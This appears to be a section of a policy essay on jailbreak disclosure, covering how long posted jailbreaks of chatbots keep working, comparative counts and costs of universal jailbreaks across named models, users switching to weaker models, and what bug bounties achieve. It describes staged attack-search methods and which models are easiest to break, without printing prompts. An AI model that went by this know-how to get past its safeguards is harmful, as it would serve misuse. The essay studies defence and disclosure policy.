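### From days to people

Harm depends on how many people copy a prompt and what they want, but the model counts only days. In Shen and colleagues' data, prompts appeared on websites an average of 23 days after they first appeared on Reddit or Discord, so a prompt that stops working in 3 days will usually have stopped before it reaches those websites.

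Long exposures are therefore worse than their length suggests. Suppose, for illustration, that 10 people copy a prompt on its first day, 20 on the second, 30 on the third and so on. After 3 days, 60 people have copied it. After 48 days, 11,760 have, nearly 200 times as many people in 16 times as many days. If one copier in 10,000 meant to hurt somebody, a 3-day exposure would almost certainly reach none of them, while a 48-day exposure would more likely than not reach at least one.

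Many casual users want to get past chatbots' refusals. Grosse and Ebert (2025), in *Prevalence of Security and Privacy Risk-Inducing Usage of AI-based Conversational Agents*, screened a representative sample of 3,270 British adults in the summer of 2024. About 36% used a chatbot at least once a week, and a quarter of the 906 regular users in the final survey had tried to get an answer that the chatbot had at first refused. That would be roughly one in eleven British adults. Most gave ordinary reasons, such as curiosity, fun or wanting the information.

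The survey defined jailbreaking broadly, so asking again more politely would probably have counted. It covered whether and why people had tried it, but not where they got the idea, so it can't show how many copied someone else's prompt. It does suggest that most people who copy a posted jailbreak will use it for something harmless. The danger comes from a small number of people with bad intentions hidden among the casual users, and those people need someone else's prompt as much as the curious do.

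### While other techniques are public

Closing one jailbreak helps a casual user's potential victims only if the user has nothing else to try. An invented example shows how quickly this reduces the value of private reporting. Suppose 40 people a year each find a different jailbreak of the same model, and a posted jailbreak works for 30 days. Private reports lead to a fix in 14 days, and r is 0.02, as before. If the jailbreaks appear at random through the year, the share of days with at least one working public prompt is 1 − e^(−m), where m is the average number of prompts working at once.

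| Finders who report privately, out of 40 | Average number of public prompts working at once | Days in the year with at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.3 | 351 |
| 10 | 2.5 | 335 |
| 30 | 1.0 | 226 |
| 40 | 0.2 | 65 |

Casual users lose 16 days of access when the first ten finders switch to private reporting, and 161 days when the last ten do. A bounty that attracts a quarter of the people who would otherwise have posted looks like a success to the company running it, but makes almost no difference to someone looking for a prompt on X. Most of the benefit comes when the last few posters switch, and they are the hardest to persuade.

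How crowded the field is depends on the model. FAR.AI's tests give the best comparison because Timm and colleagues ran the same attacks on each company's model. They used 360 harmful requests, 72 in each of five areas: chemical, biological, radiological/nuclear, explosives, and cyber. Half were technical questions with few innocent uses, and half stated their harmful purpose openly. Running 1,500 attack combinations on every request would have cost too much, so they screened the combinations in stages. A combination had to work on at least 4 of 8 requests in an area, then on half of 24 new ones, and finally on at least 75% of all 72.

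Three automated graders decided whether each answer complied, stayed on the subject and contained enough of the harmful detail. Compared with human verdicts on 600 answers, the graders wrongly flagged 2.3% of the harmless answers and missed 23.6% of the real jailbreaks, so the published counts are probably too low.

| Model, July 2026 | Universal jailbreaks in 1,000 random combinations | In 500 chosen by an expert | Estimated cost of finding one at random |
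|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | More than $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | More than $14,000 |

If the random sample is representative, more than 6 million of the 100 million possible combinations are universal jailbreaks of Grok 4.5 in at least one of the five fields. Most are similar to one another, and a good classifier could block thousands at once. But if someone reported a single prompt to SpaceXAI and the company blocked only that prompt, casual users would have about as many jailbreaks available as before. The finder would do more good by reporting the general weakness.

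Developers can block universal jailbreaks across a whole field. The expert's combinations included 10 universal jailbreaks for biology on the older Grok 4.3 and none on Grok 4.5. In the other four fields, Grok 4.5 had at least as many as Grok 4.3. The improvement in biology probably did more to protect people from biological misuse of Grok than any number of separate reports, though nobody outside SpaceXAI knows what prompted it.

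For Fable 5 and Sol, the $14,000 is a statistical lower limit on the cost of finding a jailbreak by this method. It doesn't cover attacks that adapt to the model's replies, which have succeeded against Sol. Still, it suggests that few universal jailbreaks of these two models are available to casual users, so taking one out of circulation would make a real difference.

0DIN, Mozilla's bounty scheme, runs its whole catalogue of known jailbreaks against each new model on release to see which still work. It found 130 that worked on Claude Opus 4.7, 91 on Opus 4.8 and 11 on Fable 5. Anthropic suspended Fable 5 three days after its launch, which cut that test short, so 0DIN calls 11 a minimum.

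These are a vendor's figures, but the trend probably deserves some trust, because a company that profits from worry would have little reason to exaggerate an improvement. The totals are harder to interpret because FAR.AI and 0DIN use different tests. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak of Opus 4.8, while 0DIN counted 91 working techniques. According to 0DIN's *LLM Security Rankings*, 492 of 1,385 catalogued attacks worked on GPT-5.4 in September 2026, the highest rate among the models listed. The average across 26 models was 7.2%.

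The catalogue also does not measure what casual users can get. 0DIN buys techniques from researchers who disclose them responsibly, and some may never have appeared in public. If 91 entries in a private catalogue worked on a model but none had been posted on X, people who can only copy jailbreaks could not use them. 0DIN's numbers do show that a developer can make most old techniques stop working when it releases a new model, whether or not anybody reported each one. Some jailbreaks may therefore be short-lived because of better safeguards rather than private reporting.

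### Moving to the least protected model

A casual user who can't jailbreak Fable 5 can try Grok. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* describes attackers who are refused by one model and try others until they give up, attract attention or find one that answers. It also reports that some of the building blocks that worked came from public forums and code repositories, and that a person could find them with a search engine in about 15 minutes. FAR.AI's method found a universal jailbreak of Grok 4.5, in the cyber field alone, for about $24.

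Casual users need only one person to find a jailbreak of the weakest model and post it. They can also try the same prompt on several models without learning anything new. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) tested 3,212 prompts on a range of models. Only 151 (4.7%) worked at least nine times in ten on every model, and 215 almost never worked on any. The rest worked on some models and not others, or only some of the time. A prompt that was reliable on one model was more likely to be reliable on models built from the same base model than on models built from a different one.

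A jailbreak is less likely to affect every company's models than the famous cross-model cases suggest. A casual user whose prompt fails on one model learns little about whether it will work on another. If the finder reports a jailbreak privately to one developer, that company may block it while it still works elsewhere, and the user will often discover this within minutes.

The benefit of privately reporting a jailbreak to the best-defended developer therefore depends on how much more capable its model is than the best one casual users can still jailbreak. That gap is large for tasks only the strongest models can do, such as finding unknown flaws in well-tested software, but it may be close to zero for a recipe that an older model can provide just as well. FAR.AI's tests don't show how large the gap is for most requests, because the graders checked whether answers were detailed and relevant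 but not whether they were correct. Open-weight models narrow the gap further, because developers can't patch copies that people have already downloaded.

Switching to another model, however, requires another account and sometimes a payment, and each attempt gives a developer another chance to notice. Someone acting on an angry impulse may lose interest after two refusals. Fewer people carry on through five models, but they have the strongest reasons to, so the safeguards on the first model probably stop a smaller share of dangerous users than of curious ones.

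Privately reporting a jailbreak accomplishes little on a weakly defended model, because many techniques work and people rediscover them easily. It accomplishes more on a well-defended model with few working jailbreaks, particularly if the model can do things that others can't. OpenAI and Anthropic already spend their bounty money roughly this way, but their concentration on biology leaves out cyberattacks, where the gap between the most capable models and the rest is easiest to demonstrate.

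### What a bounty adds to private reporting

A bounty can slow the spread by persuading somebody to report a jailbreak they would have posted, or by paying people to find jailbreaks that others would have found and posted later. In the model, persuading a poster to report shortens a posted prompt's lifetime, and finding a technique early can eliminate that lifetime entirely if the developer fixes the technique before anybody else discovers it. Anthropic's tests of unreleased classifiers do this best because the system isn't public yet.

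Neither effect has been quantified. The published results include how many people entered and whether anyone won, but not how many entrants would otherwise have posted their jailbreaks. Pliny and others like him don't take part, and the NDAs deter some people who might otherwise have joined. A programme that mostly attracts people who would never have posted anything does little to reduce posting, though it may still improve the safeguards.

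A bounty might also increase the number of jailbreaks, because it gives more people a reason to look for them. Most entrants win nothing, but they may still leave with a prompt that worked on some of the questions. The NDA forbids them to publish it but doesn't stop them from using what they learned on another company's model, and they have less reason to be discreet than a paid finder. This risk is speculative and there are no known cases, though an NDA would make cases harder to discover.

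### Data that would settle it

Developers already hold most of the necessary records. For each private report, someone would need to record the day it arrived, the day of the fix, whether the fix covered one prompt or the whole technique, and the first day the same technique appeared in public. Those dates would give F and r directly. Barton-Cooper and Gleave's proposal to publish the time to fix for each model would give only F.

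The sample could be fairly small. If a developer fixed each of 100 reported techniques in 14 days, about 24 of them should have appeared in public before the fix if r is 0.02, and about 7 if r is 0.005. Companies may not receive 100 reports of universal jailbreaks in a year, but they could include narrow ones. Agreeing on when two prompts use the same technique is harder, and an outside body would be better placed than a developer to judge that.

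To count casual users, a developer would have to count the accounts that sent copies of each prompt before and after the fix. Piet and colleagues' other tool, active monitoring, does part of this. It separates the reusable part of a suspicious prompt from the question attached to it, combines that part with other questions known to be harmful, and checks whether the model answers. It missed 4.1% of jailbreaks and wrongly flagged 1% of harmless requests, so it is too inaccurate to block traffic but probably good enough for counting. Developers could publish the number of accounts without publishing the prompt.

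Measuring the effect of bounties requires a comparison group. When a programme has more qualified applicants than places, the developer could choose participants at random and record what accepted and rejected applicants post over the next six months. If the accepted applicants posted fewer jailbreaks, the bounty would have diverted some of them from public release. Applicants are more cooperative than typical posters, so the result might not apply to people like Pliny. The developer could help address this by opening a bounty for one field or model several months before another, so that researchers could track public posts about both.

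A research group could collect new prompts as people post them and run each one daily on all the leading models until it stops working, much as Gasmi and colleagues planned to do at longer intervals. This wouldn't require any developer's help, and it would show how long a posted prompt lasts on each company's model and how often casual users could move to another. Without the developers' permission, the group would need a steady supply of accounts, since sending forbidden requests every day can quickly get accounts banned.
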